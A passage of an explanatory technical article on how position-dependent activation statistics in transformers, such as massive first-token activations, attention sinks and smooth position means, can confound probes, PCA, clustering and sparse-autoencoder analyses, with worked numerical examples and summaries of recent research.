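# Position-dependent activation statistics as confounds in transformer analyses

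## What position statistics are and how they confound an analysis

Position-dependent activation statistics are patterns in a transformer's activations that come from a token's position in the text, regardless of its meaning. Researchers study activations to learn what a model represents, and they can easily mistake an effect of position for a concept the model has learned.

### The model and the tools

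A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is the token's activation, and the Euclidean length of that vector is the activation norm.

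Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The software for Llama and Mistral models puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text, while Qwen models go without one. When every text starts with the same BOS token, that token's activation must also be the same in every text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reports exactly zero variation in this activation across eight prompts, at every layer measured in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

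Most current models also contain normalization layers, which rescale a token's vector to a standard size before each block uses it. The next block's computation then depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length, so a coordinate can grow very large without much harm, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. An analyst who copies activations directly from the residual stream gets them before this rescaling. Much of the trouble with position arises because the analyst measures unnormalized vectors while the model computes with normalized ones.

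Position encodings give a model information about word order. Older models learn one vector per position and add it to the token's vector, which puts position into the residual stream from the start. Most newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares (the queries and keys) by an angle that grows with position, so the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding adds nothing directly to the residual stream, but absolute position still shows up in these models' attention patterns. Ruscio and colleagues trace this partly to the causal mask and partly to position-dependent content in the residual stream.

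Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, called the first principal component or PC1. The PC1 share is the fraction of the total variance that lies along it. Clustering, commonly done with k-means, groups activations that lie close together. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on activations to predict some property of the text or the model. Analysts often score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary, and analysts hope that each direction represents something meaningful. Principal component analysis, k-means and SAE training all use squared distances, which give long vectors a lot of weight.

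### Three kinds of position statistic

The most conspicuous kind is an extreme vector on a few tokens, usually the first token of the text and sometimes a delimiter. Ruscio and colleagues found that the first token's norm is about 14 times the typical norm later in the text, in both Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Other models have much larger ratios. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) reports that tokens at document boundaries reach 37 times the scale of regular tokens, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of a hundred or more for Llama-3-8B. Nearly all of the length of these vectors comes from a few very large coordinates, called massive activations.

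Smooth position directions are less obvious. The average activation changes gradually along them with token position, so tokens close together in the text also lie close together in activation space. No single activation looks odd, and a histogram of norms would not reveal these directions.

The remaining kind is a drift in norm or variance along the sequence. If attention at position i simply averages the i vectors available to it, and these are independent with variance σ², the average has variance σ²/i. The hundredth token then has a hundredth of the first token's variance. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) derives this decay for a model with random weights and finds that measurements follow the curve almost exactly, so the drift doesn't require training. The drift also persists in trained models. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fed random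 tokens to Llama-2-7B and saw the variance fall sharply with position immediately after the attention averaging step in an early layer. An earlier paper, *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), had already found position information in this variance in models with no position encoding.

A drift in variance affects an analysis differently from a smooth direction. If the average activation stays constant and only the spread around it shrinks symmetrically, a linear probe cannot use the change to rank late tokens above early ones, but a clustering algorithm or a nonlinear probe can. How far the drift extends depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much the norm varies from text to text at each position of a prompt. In Llama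 and Qwen models, the start of the prompt stood out and the variation levelled off after the first few tokens, but in Gemma it stayed high across many layers.

### Position as a confound

Position becomes a confound when it affects the activations and is also associated with the label or with the analyst's choice of tokens. The activations can then be associated with the label even if the model does not represent the concept anywhere. Let h be the activation, y the label and p the position. If h and y both depend on p, they will generally be associated, even if they are independent at every fixed value of p.

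Suppose a researcher collects product reviews, each 100 tokens long, to test whether a model represents when the reviewer is giving a verdict. Reviewers tend to give their verdict late, so the positive examples (tokens within a verdict) are spread evenly over positions 41 to 100, and the negative examples (other tokens) over positions 1 to 60. Suppose also that the model has no representation of verdicts, and that each activation is a fixed direction multiplied by the token's position, plus a little noise. A linear probe will learn that direction, since nothing else in the data helps, and its scores will rank tokens by position. A positive token then always outranks a negative one unless both fall between positions 41 and 60. That happens for one pair in nine, and the probe ranks those pairs correctly half the time. The AUROC is therefore 1 − 1/18, or about 0.94.

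Most researchers would be pleased with a score of 0.94, and testing on held-out reviews won't expose the problem because those have the same layout. Comparing only tokens from positions 41 to 60 would expose it, since the score drops to 0.5 there. Testing on reviews that open with the verdict would also expose it, since this swaps the two position ranges and the same probe then scores 0.06.

Variables other than position can confound an analysis in the same way. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effect of task format, which differed between the source datasets. Position deserves separate treatment because it affects every activation and because labels in natural text often tend to occur at particular positions.

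How often and how strongly position confounds an analysis varies. *ROM* (2026) describes a probe that separates efficient reasoning from overthinking with 85.9% accuracy. A classifier given only the token's index and the response length got 50.3%, so position does not explain the probe's accuracy.

Position was a weak confound in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from a model's written-out reasoning into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and trained probes to predict which copies would produce the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning work more often. They point out that a probe could therefore detect an activation's position and predict the success rate at that position. To measure this effect, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same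 position and retrained the probes. The AUROC was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B, against 0.84 and 0.80 with the true labels.

Position mattered more in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which sorted stretches of mathematical reasoning into eight operations, such as recalling a formula or stating the final answer. For Qwen3-8B, position alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, while a probe on the activations gave 0.94. The probe's score should therefore be compared with 0.72 rather than with 0.5, the score expected by chance. When Jeong and colleagues compared only stretches from similar relative positions, the probe's AUROC still stayed above 0.91.

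Sometimes a probe provides little information beyond position. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a failing line of reasoning becomes unrecoverable. That step tends to come late, at a median of 70% to 75% of the way through. No single probe tested located it better than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning, though an average of five probes did beat the rule under one of two training set-ups.

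An analysis without labels can also go wrong because of which tokens it includes or how much weight it gives each one. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measures how much of its depth a model uses and compares the result with a reference value. Gemma-3-12b, whose first token has 11 times the usual norm at one layer, was the only model to score above the reference. Its score fell below the reference under every control for that extreme token, and scaling all tokens to the same norm was enough to bring it down.

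### How much one token can weigh

A factor of 11 or 14 may not sound like much when a text has over a hundred tokens. But the tools work with squares. Take a text of T tokens in which one token has norm r and each of the others has norm 1. The total squared norm is r² + (T − 1), and the extreme token holds

r² / (r² + T − 1)

of it. With r = 14 and T = 128 this is 196/323, or about 61%. With r = 50 it is about 95%. Longer texts dilute the effect, though slowly if r is large:

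| Norm ratio r | Share at T = 128 | Share at T = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 49% | 6% |
| 14 | 61% | 9% |
| 37 | 92% | 40% |
| 50 | 95% | 55% |
| 100 | 99% | 83% |

Adding more texts of the same length does not help, because each text adds its own extreme token. If that token is BOS, its vector is the same in every text.

The formula also gives a lower bound on the share of the total squared norm that the leading direction accounts for. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues write M for the squared norm of the first token, R for the summed squared norms of all the others, and c for M/R. They prove that this share is at least (c + α)/(c + 1), where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. Setting α to 0 gives c/(c + 1), which is the formula above, and any alignment raises the bound. The theorem applies to raw activations, whereas principal component analysis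 first subtracts the overall mean. Subtracting the mean makes little difference if the ordinary tokens average near zero. In that case, for r = 14 and T = 128, the share falls from 60.7% to 60.5%.

Real models show this effect. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found PC1 shares between 70% and 99.9% in the middle layers of the models they examined, using texts of at most 128 tokens. The share in Llama-3.1-8B was 97%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 64 under the formula if every text is 128 tokens long. Excluding the first position reduced the share to 3%. PC1 in that model is therefore approximately a first-token detector, and an analyst who gave it a semantic label would be labeling the BOS marker. In Qwen-2.5-7B, excluding the first position left the share at 99.7%, so this fix does not work for every model.

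Averaging a text's activations into one vector, as many analysts do before training a probe, does not remove the effect of an extreme token either. The average contains the extreme vector divided by the number of tokens, T. With r = 50, this contribution has length 1 in a text of 50 tokens, the same as an ordinary activation, and 0.25 in a text of 200. A probe could then distinguish two sets of texts that differ only in length, and length often correlates with topic, source or difficulty.

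### The order of work

An analyst should first measure how well position predicts the activations and, if there are labels, how well position alone predicts the labels. The next step is to decide whether position is a nuisance at all. A model may well represent that an argument is nearly over, and a correction that removes everything associated with position would remove that information too. If a correction is needed, the analyst can leave out certain tokens, rescale the activations, or subtract the part that position predicts. They should then re-run the analysis from the beginning, because components, clusters and probe weights all change with the data. Finally, they should report the results before and after correction alongside the result from position alone. *ROM* does this, reporting 85.9% originally, 50.3% from position alone, 86.4% after regressing position out of the activations,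 and 86.1% on tokens matched for position.

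## Very large activations on the first token and on delimiters

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models give the first few tokens a large share of attention even when those tokens mean little, and called them attention sinks. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported very large activations on the same tokens and called them massive activations. As a rule of thumb, it counts a coordinate as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, the largest magnitude is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short text qualify as massive.

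These coordinates increase the token's norm by a much smaller factor than their ratio to the median magnitude. A token with 4,096 coordinates of magnitude 0.2 has a norm of 0.2 × √4,096, or 12.8. A token with one coordinate of 2,600 has a norm about 200 times as large, although that coordinate is 13,000 times the median. The ratio of norms is even smaller in real models because ordinary tokens also have some larger coordinates.

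### From the early layers to the late ones

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models block by block. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's activations look ordinary until the feed-forward block of the second layer outputs huge values in a few coordinates. These values stay in the residual stream, and the next blocks' contributions to the same coordinates are two to three orders of magnitude smaller. In the 31st of the 32 layers, the feed-forward block outputs values of about the same size with the opposite sign, and the coordinates return to normal.

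Other models follow the same course at different depths (layers counted from 1):

| Model | Layers | Values appear in layer | Values cancel in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Ruscio and colleagues measured the norm of the BOS token at several depths in two other models (layers counted from 0):

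| Depth | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 0 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Layer 5 | 593.7 | 265.0 |
| Layer 11 | 593.3 | 265.1 |
| Layer 15 | 594.7 | 265.1 |
| Layer 20 | 594.6 | 268.8 |
| Last layer (27 or 31) | 248.0 | 325.8 |

Since these norms are about 14 times the typical one, an ordinary token in the middle layers has a norm of roughly 42 in Llama and 19 in Mistral. The plateau is very flat in both models. In the last row, the norm falls by more than half in Llama but rises in Mistral. A norm combines all coordinates, so the massive ones may have disappeared while others grew. Still, an analyst can't assume that activations from the last layer are free of the problem.

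### What the feed-forward block computes

The feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen models compute

FFN(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h),

where h is the token's normalized activation, the three W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU works as a smooth switch. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. When the switch is open, both factors are proportional to h, so doubling the input quadruples the output.

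*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* builds its explanation on this squaring. For tokens that develop massive activations in Llama-2-7B, it treats SiLU as leaving its input unchanged. Each output coordinate k is then a quadratic function of h, and for the massive coordinates a single direction s dominates that function:

FFN(h)_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

The direction s is nearly the same for every massive coordinate, and only the factor λ_k differs. Therefore, only tokens whose vectors point along s produce very large values in the massive coordinates, and they do so in all of them at once, in about the same proportions.

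Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption that SiLU leaves its input unchanged in six models. If it did, the cosine similarity between input and output and the ratio of their norms would both be 1. The values were 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama-2-7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B. Mao and colleagues accept the assumption only for Llama-2-7B, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has similar values, 0.92 and 0.77.

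Mao and colleagues' own explanation centres on one coordinate of the block's input, coordinate 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. For the first token of a random sequence, this coordinate had a value of 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. As its value x grows, SiLU keeps the hidden units whose weight on coordinate 894 is positive and shuts off the rest, and the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. A single column of W_down supplies nearly all of that vector, and the column is concentrated on the massive coordinates. To test this, the researchers fed the block random numbers. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742.

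The sign of x matters in this account. A purely quadratic formula gives the same output for h and −h, but Mao and colleagues found that the massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B survived when they set the coordinate to +25 and disappeared when they set it to −25. The formula can't explain this difference because it leaves out the closed switch.

The same experiment also counts against the gating account. Mao and colleagues overwrote the first token's coordinate in ten sentences and measured the share of the next layer's attention that went to that token. The share was 0.89 at the coordinate's natural value of 8.8, stayed near 0.89 down to −2.5, and fell only below about −7.5, to 0.46. The sink therefore persisted at zero, where the coordinate contributes nothing to the block's output. The sink doesn't require a large value in this coordinate, though one may be sufficient. Either the rest of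 the input is enough to produce massive activations, or the sink can form without them.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the amplification to the normalization step just before the feed-forward block. Normalization ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned scale factor. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation is concentrated in the coordinates with the largest factors, so it enters the feed-forward block with a larger norm than other tokens' activations, and the block amplifies it further. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* folds these scale factors into the weight matrices that follow, so the two papers differ on this point mainly in where they count the factors.

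Results differ on whether a single layer produces these activations. Shi and colleagues find one such layer in every model family they examine, but the table above lists two for Qwen2.5-7B. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that many layers write to the same coordinate in a model with 51 million parameters, so changing the weights of one layer was not enough to control that coordinate. One layer produces the jump in many large models, but analysts should look for it in each model separately.

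Massive activations don't depend on this kind of feed-forward block either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard block, 688 when a plain linear layer replaced it, and 637 when extra attention layers replaced it. With either replacement, the values built up gradually over several layers. Squaring explains why the jump is so sudden and large, but some growth happens without it.

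### Why the first token

The causal mask makes the first token's computation unlike any other. Attention assigns weights by exponentiating a score for each available token and dividing by the sum. The first token has only itself available, so its weight on itself is exp(score)/exp(score) = 1, whatever the score is. Rotary encoding changes only the scores and so makes no difference here. If N is normalization and A is the matrix that combines the value and output weights of all heads, one layer does the following to the first token's activation x:

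u = x + A N(x)

x_next = u + FFN(N(u))

No other token appears in these equations. The first layer's output depends only on the token's embedding, and each later layer's output depends only on the output of the layer before it. This is why Ruscio and colleagues found no variation across prompts. In Qwen models, the activation at the first position changes between texts only when the first token does.

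This argument explains why the activation is constant but not why it is large. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the matrix A steers nearly any token in first position towards the direction s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary token in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Depending on the model, 98.4% to 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, and they rarely did so at later positions. The tokens that didn't develop them in first position were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

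In models with rotary and some other position encodings, when a text repeats one token, all the copies have identical activations in every layer, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. The second copy attends to two identical vectors, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so it gets the same attention output as the first copy. All the copies develop massive activations, so attention spreads over them. In Llama-3-8B, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 99% on natural text to zero on repeated tokens. In GPT-2 XL, it was still 62% on repeated tokens, because learned position vectors make the copies different.

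If a chat template and the tokenizer each add a BOS token, the text starts with two of them. By the same argument, in a Llama or Mistral model the second has exactly the same extreme activation as the first, so an analyst who drops only the first position will still include the second token's extreme activation.

### From massive activation to attention sink

Each attention block sees the activation after normalization. Leaving out the learned scale factors, the normalization in Llama models is

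N(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖,

where d is the number of coordinates. The two largest massive activations in Llama-2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507. Take a token with these two values and 4,094 other coordinates of magnitude 0.2. Its norm is about 2,968, and normalization multiplies everything by 64/2,968. The two large values become 55 and −32, and the others shrink to about 0.004. In an ordinary token whose coordinates were all 0.2, each would become 1. Normalization has thus almost erased everything that distinguished this token from others with massive activations.

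Tokens with massive activations end up with nearly the same vector because their massive coordinates keep nearly fixed proportions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports cosine similarities close to 1 between these tokens after the jump, although they differed before it. The keys that attention heads compute from them are therefore also nearly constant and occupy only one or two dimensions. A head can learn queries that match this nearly constant key, which makes the token a sink for that head.

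Gu and colleagues examined whether vector length or angle explains the first token's high attention scores in Llama-3-8B. An attention score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. The first token's key is shorter than other keys, despite the token's huge norm in the residual stream, but its cosine with the query is so much larger that it more than makes up for this. The first token's value vector, which is what a head passes on from a token it attends to, is also short, so a head that gives most of its attention to the first token adds little to the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that this contribution is nearly the same at every position, much like a constant bias.

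According to Xiao and colleagues, a sink is useful because attention weights must sum to one. When no earlier token is relevant to a head, the head must still assign its weight to some token, and the first token is visible from every position. When they let Llama-2-13B attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. The meaning of those first four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

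Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at one layer of Llama-2-7B, which made the perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts changed almost nothing. The model depends on these values, but their exact size carries almost no information about the text. An analyst can therefore remove them from copied activations with little loss, but should not zero them inside a running model.

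### The BOS token or the first position

Ruscio and colleagues tested whether the sink follows the BOS token by moving or replacing that token. They scored each position by the highest average attention that any head gives it. With BOS at position 8 (counting from 0), that position scored 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. When they replaced BOS at position 0 with a random uncommon token, that position scored below 0.05 in Llama. Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no BOS, scored 1.00 at position 0. They conclude that the sink attaches to a token, and that Qwen uses whichever token comes first as the sink.

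The evidence for part of this is weak. Position 0 still scored 0.59 in Llama after BOS had moved to position 8, so the old sink did not disappear. In Mistral, the random token scored below 0.40, but BOS had scored only 0.27 in its normal place, so the test can't show that the random token suppressed anything.

The random-token result for Llama also conflicts with other work. Mao and colleagues fed the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens without BOS, and the first token developed massive activations. Ruscio and colleagues measured attention rather than activations, which might account for the difference. But Gu and colleagues also measured attention, and when they gave Llama-3-8B text made entirely of random tokens, 91% of heads had a sink on the first token. Together, the results suggest that being first is usually enough to make a token a sink, and that a BOS token attracts attention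 at any position. Texts with a BOS in the middle, such as several documents joined together, may therefore have more than one extreme token.

In Qwen, the identity of the first token can also affect activations at later positions, which creates a further risk for probes. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-3B texts that differed only in their first token and recorded what certain heads wrote at position 64. In two heads of layer 5, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the output. The sink can still be nearly constant, because these percentages are shares of a total variation that may be small. If one class of texts usually starts with "Question" and another with "The", a trace of that difference can reach every later token, and dropping the first token won't remove it.

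### Delimiters and other short words

Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups according to which tokens carry massive activations:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama-2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first period or line break | Llama-2-7B and its chat version |
| First token, delimiters such as periods, commas and line breaks, and some words such as "and", "from" and "of" | Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

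The three sizes of Llama-2 fall into three different groups, so neither model family nor size reliably predicts a model's group. In Llama-2-70B, numerals can also have massive activations, but only in contexts such as dates. In Mixtral, the tokens with massive activations mostly occur early in a 4,096-token text, so even massive activations on ordinary words are related to position.

Delimiters with very large activations are harder to deal with than the first token because their position varies. In Llama-2-7B, the second token with such activations is at the end of the first sentence or line. Two sets of texts with opening sentences of different lengths will have it at different positions, and a text without a period or a line break won't have it at all.

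*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* proposes a mechanism for the large activations on delimiters. The embeddings of delimiters line up closely with the learned scale factors of the early normalization layers, so these tokens are unusually large after normalization. In many early attention heads, a delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever precedes it. Its attention output is therefore close to what it would be in first position, and the later steps are the same as for the first token. The same process could explain why a BOS token in the middle of a text becomes a sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues give a different kind of reason, which is that delimiters carry little meaning, so overwriting their activations loses little information.

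### How they develop during training

Massive activations and sinks arise early in training. Gu and colleagues trained a model with about 60 million parameters and saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. They also found sinks in a model as small as Pythia-14M, and found that sinks differed little between base models and their chat versions.

The coordinates that have massive activations depend on the random seed, so a list of them is specific to one trained model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed. Their top three coordinates did not overlap. They were 357, 130 and 966 in one version; 110, 345 and 27 in another; and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The layer where massive activations first appeared and the position of the sink also varied across seeds, and the sink was not always on the first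 token. Within one training run, the top three coordinates settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

The sink token's squared norm also becomes more concentrated in a few coordinates as training continues. In Pythia-410M, the top three coordinates held 55% of it at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. These coordinates are partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Zeroing only the largest coordinate may therefore leave much of the sink in place.

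*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also examines a possible benefit during training, separate from the model's predictions on a given text. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there. Normalization divides the gradient by the token's overall scale, so a larger activation gets a smaller gradient. When the researchers removed individual large coordinates, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the remaining scale, as this explanation predicts. The explanation accounts for a minimum size but not for why growth stops, which the paper attributes to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. The typical size of the sink token's coordinates peaked and then fell with weight decay but kept rising without it. These interventions used a model with 51 million parameters, although Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw a similar effect at 7 billion,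 where the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 without weight decay.

### Models without sinks or massive activations

Shi and colleagues regard attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, sinks appear right after the massive activations do, and masking some of the first token's coordinates before attention makes the sinks weaker. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the two phenomena are separable. Their evidence is stronger because they trained new models instead of altering a finished one. In their results for 7-billion-parameter models, a head counts as having a sink if some token in the first half of the text gets more than 30% of its attention on average.

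| Change to the model | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Fixed gate on each attention output channel | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |
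| Gate on each channel, computed from the current activation | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current activation | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |

Changing the normalization nearly removed massive activations but left the sinks. Training only on later positions reduced the sinks and made the activations ten times as large. Shi and colleagues may well be right about how sinks arise in a standard model such as Qwen3-4B, but other models can form them differently. An attention map therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model has massive activations, so analysts need to measure the activations directly.

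The gates in the last two rows remove both. A gate multiplies the output of attention by a number the model computes from the current token, so it can switch a head off directly, without a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this design in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* and trained models with it on 3.5 trillion tokens. They found no attention sink in either ordinary models or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward weights for each token. The gate has to depend on the text, because a fixed gate left most sinks in place.

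Other designs change the softmax. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave every head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that belong to no token. The model performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations. Adding a learned sink token at the start of each text did not remove the massive activations. A simpler variant adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way, but its perplexity still rose to 29,214 when they cut off the first tokens, so the model still relied on those tokens. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which does not require the weights to sum to one, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

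The evidence for gating comes from large training runs, and the evidence for learned softmax terms from small models. Even if a model's description mentions one of these designs, that doesn't settle whether the model has extreme activations. An analyst can check by running varied texts through the model, with and without BOS, and listing the tokens with the largest norms at each layer.

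## Position signals across the rest of the sequence

Activations still depend on position after every token with an extreme activation is removed. Their average shifts gradually from the start of a text to its end, and their spread and the similarity between neighbouring tokens' activations can also change. These signals are less conspicuous than extreme activations, but they affect nearly every token.

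### Splitting activations into position and text

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, take C texts of T tokens each and write h(c,t) for the activation at position t of text c, at a given layer. They split it into four parts:

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

- μ is the average of h(c,t) over all texts and positions.
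- pos(t) is the average of h(c,t) over texts at position t, minus μ. This is the position mean.
- ctx(c) is the average of h(c,t) over the positions of text c, minus μ. This is the text mean.
- resid(c,t) is whatever remains.

This split is a two-way analysis of variance. The factors are position and text, and the outcome is a vector instead of a single number.

Here is a constructed example with one coordinate, two texts and three positions:

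| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average | ctx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| Text B | 4 | 5 | 12 | 7 | +1 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 10 | μ = 6 | |
| pos | −3 | −1 | +4 | | |

The last token of text B has the value 12, which is 6 + 4 + 1 plus a residual of 1. The squared distances of all six values from μ add up to 62. Position accounts for 52 of this, text for 6 and the residuals for 4, so position explains 84% of the variance. For real activations, the analyst adds up these sums over all coordinates.

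The sums add up exactly because both texts have a token at every position. If texts differ in length, only the longer ones contribute to the averages at late positions, so those averages also reflect whatever long texts have in common. Using too few texts makes position appear to explain more variance than it does. Even if all the values were independent noise, the position means from C texts of T tokens each would explain (T − 1)/(CT − 1) of the variance on average. That is 40% in this small table, but less than 0.02% with 6,400 texts of 512 tokens.

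### The curve of position means

Song and Zhong computed position means for four older models (GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama-2-7B). They dropped the first token of every text as an artefact, so their results describe only the rest of the sequence. In all four models, the position means form a smooth curve, often a spiral, that occupies roughly 8 to 13 dimensions of an activation space that has 768 to 4,096 dimensions, depending on the model.

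The position means span few dimensions because they vary smoothly with position, and a few low-frequency waves can approximate a smooth curve. Song and Zhong prove this for the matrix of cosine similarities between position means. If the matrix's finite differences up to order m stay bounded, k cosine waves approximate it with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/(8k)^m. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for over 99% of the matrix.

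The smoothness depends on the training data. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems, the position means jumped from one position to the next, and the ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the matrix. A smooth curve is therefore not a safe assumption for a model trained on data with fixed slots.

Natural text could itself cause mean activations to vary with position, since documents tend to open with titles and introductions. To test this, Song and Zhong fed random tokens to BLOOM. The position means formed a similar curve, so the curve comes largely from the model, at least in BLOOM.

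The size of the position means differs a lot between models. Song and Zhong measure it by dividing the size of the position means along their strongest direction by the size of all activations (minus μ) along theirs. The table gives averages over layers, with a range where datasets differ:

| Model | Position encoding | Relative size | Cosine with text means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 0.76–0.84 | 0.04–0.05 |
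| BERT | Learned vectors | 0.76–0.78 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BLOOM | Attention penalty that grows with distance | 0.30–0.31 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 0.07–0.21 | 0.19–0.32 |

In GPT-2 on web text, the relative size stays above 0.97 up to layer 8, then falls to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at the last layer. The square of the relative size is a ratio of variances, so up to layer 8, position alone produces about 95% as much variance along one direction as the activations have along PC1. PC1 in these layers is very probably a position axis, even without the first token. Song and Zhong suggest that the signal fades at the end because the last layer feeds directly into the next-token prediction, which no longer requires it.

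Llama 2's low numbers may reflect massive activations rather than weak position signals. On web text, over 95% of the squared length of its position means lies along a single direction at every depth between the first and the last measured, and their relative size barely changes over those depths. Massive activations would produce this pattern. Llama-2-7B has them on the first period or line break as well as on the first token. Song and Zhong removed only the first token, so a few delimiters with huge norms would inflate the total they compare the position means with.

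Song and Zhong also describe position means and text means as nearly orthogonal. The cosines support this for GPT-2 and BERT, where they are below the roughly 0.1 expected for random vectors. In Llama 2, the cosines are two to three times that value, so position and text overlap somewhat.

### Why rotary models still carry absolute position

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) writes the rotary attention score between tokens i and j as

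x_i W_Q R(i−j) W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ,

where x_i and x_j are the tokens' activations, W_Q and W_K produce queries and keys, and R is the rotation. The rotation depends only on the distance i − j. But if x_i and x_j already contain a position signal, that signal enters the score too.

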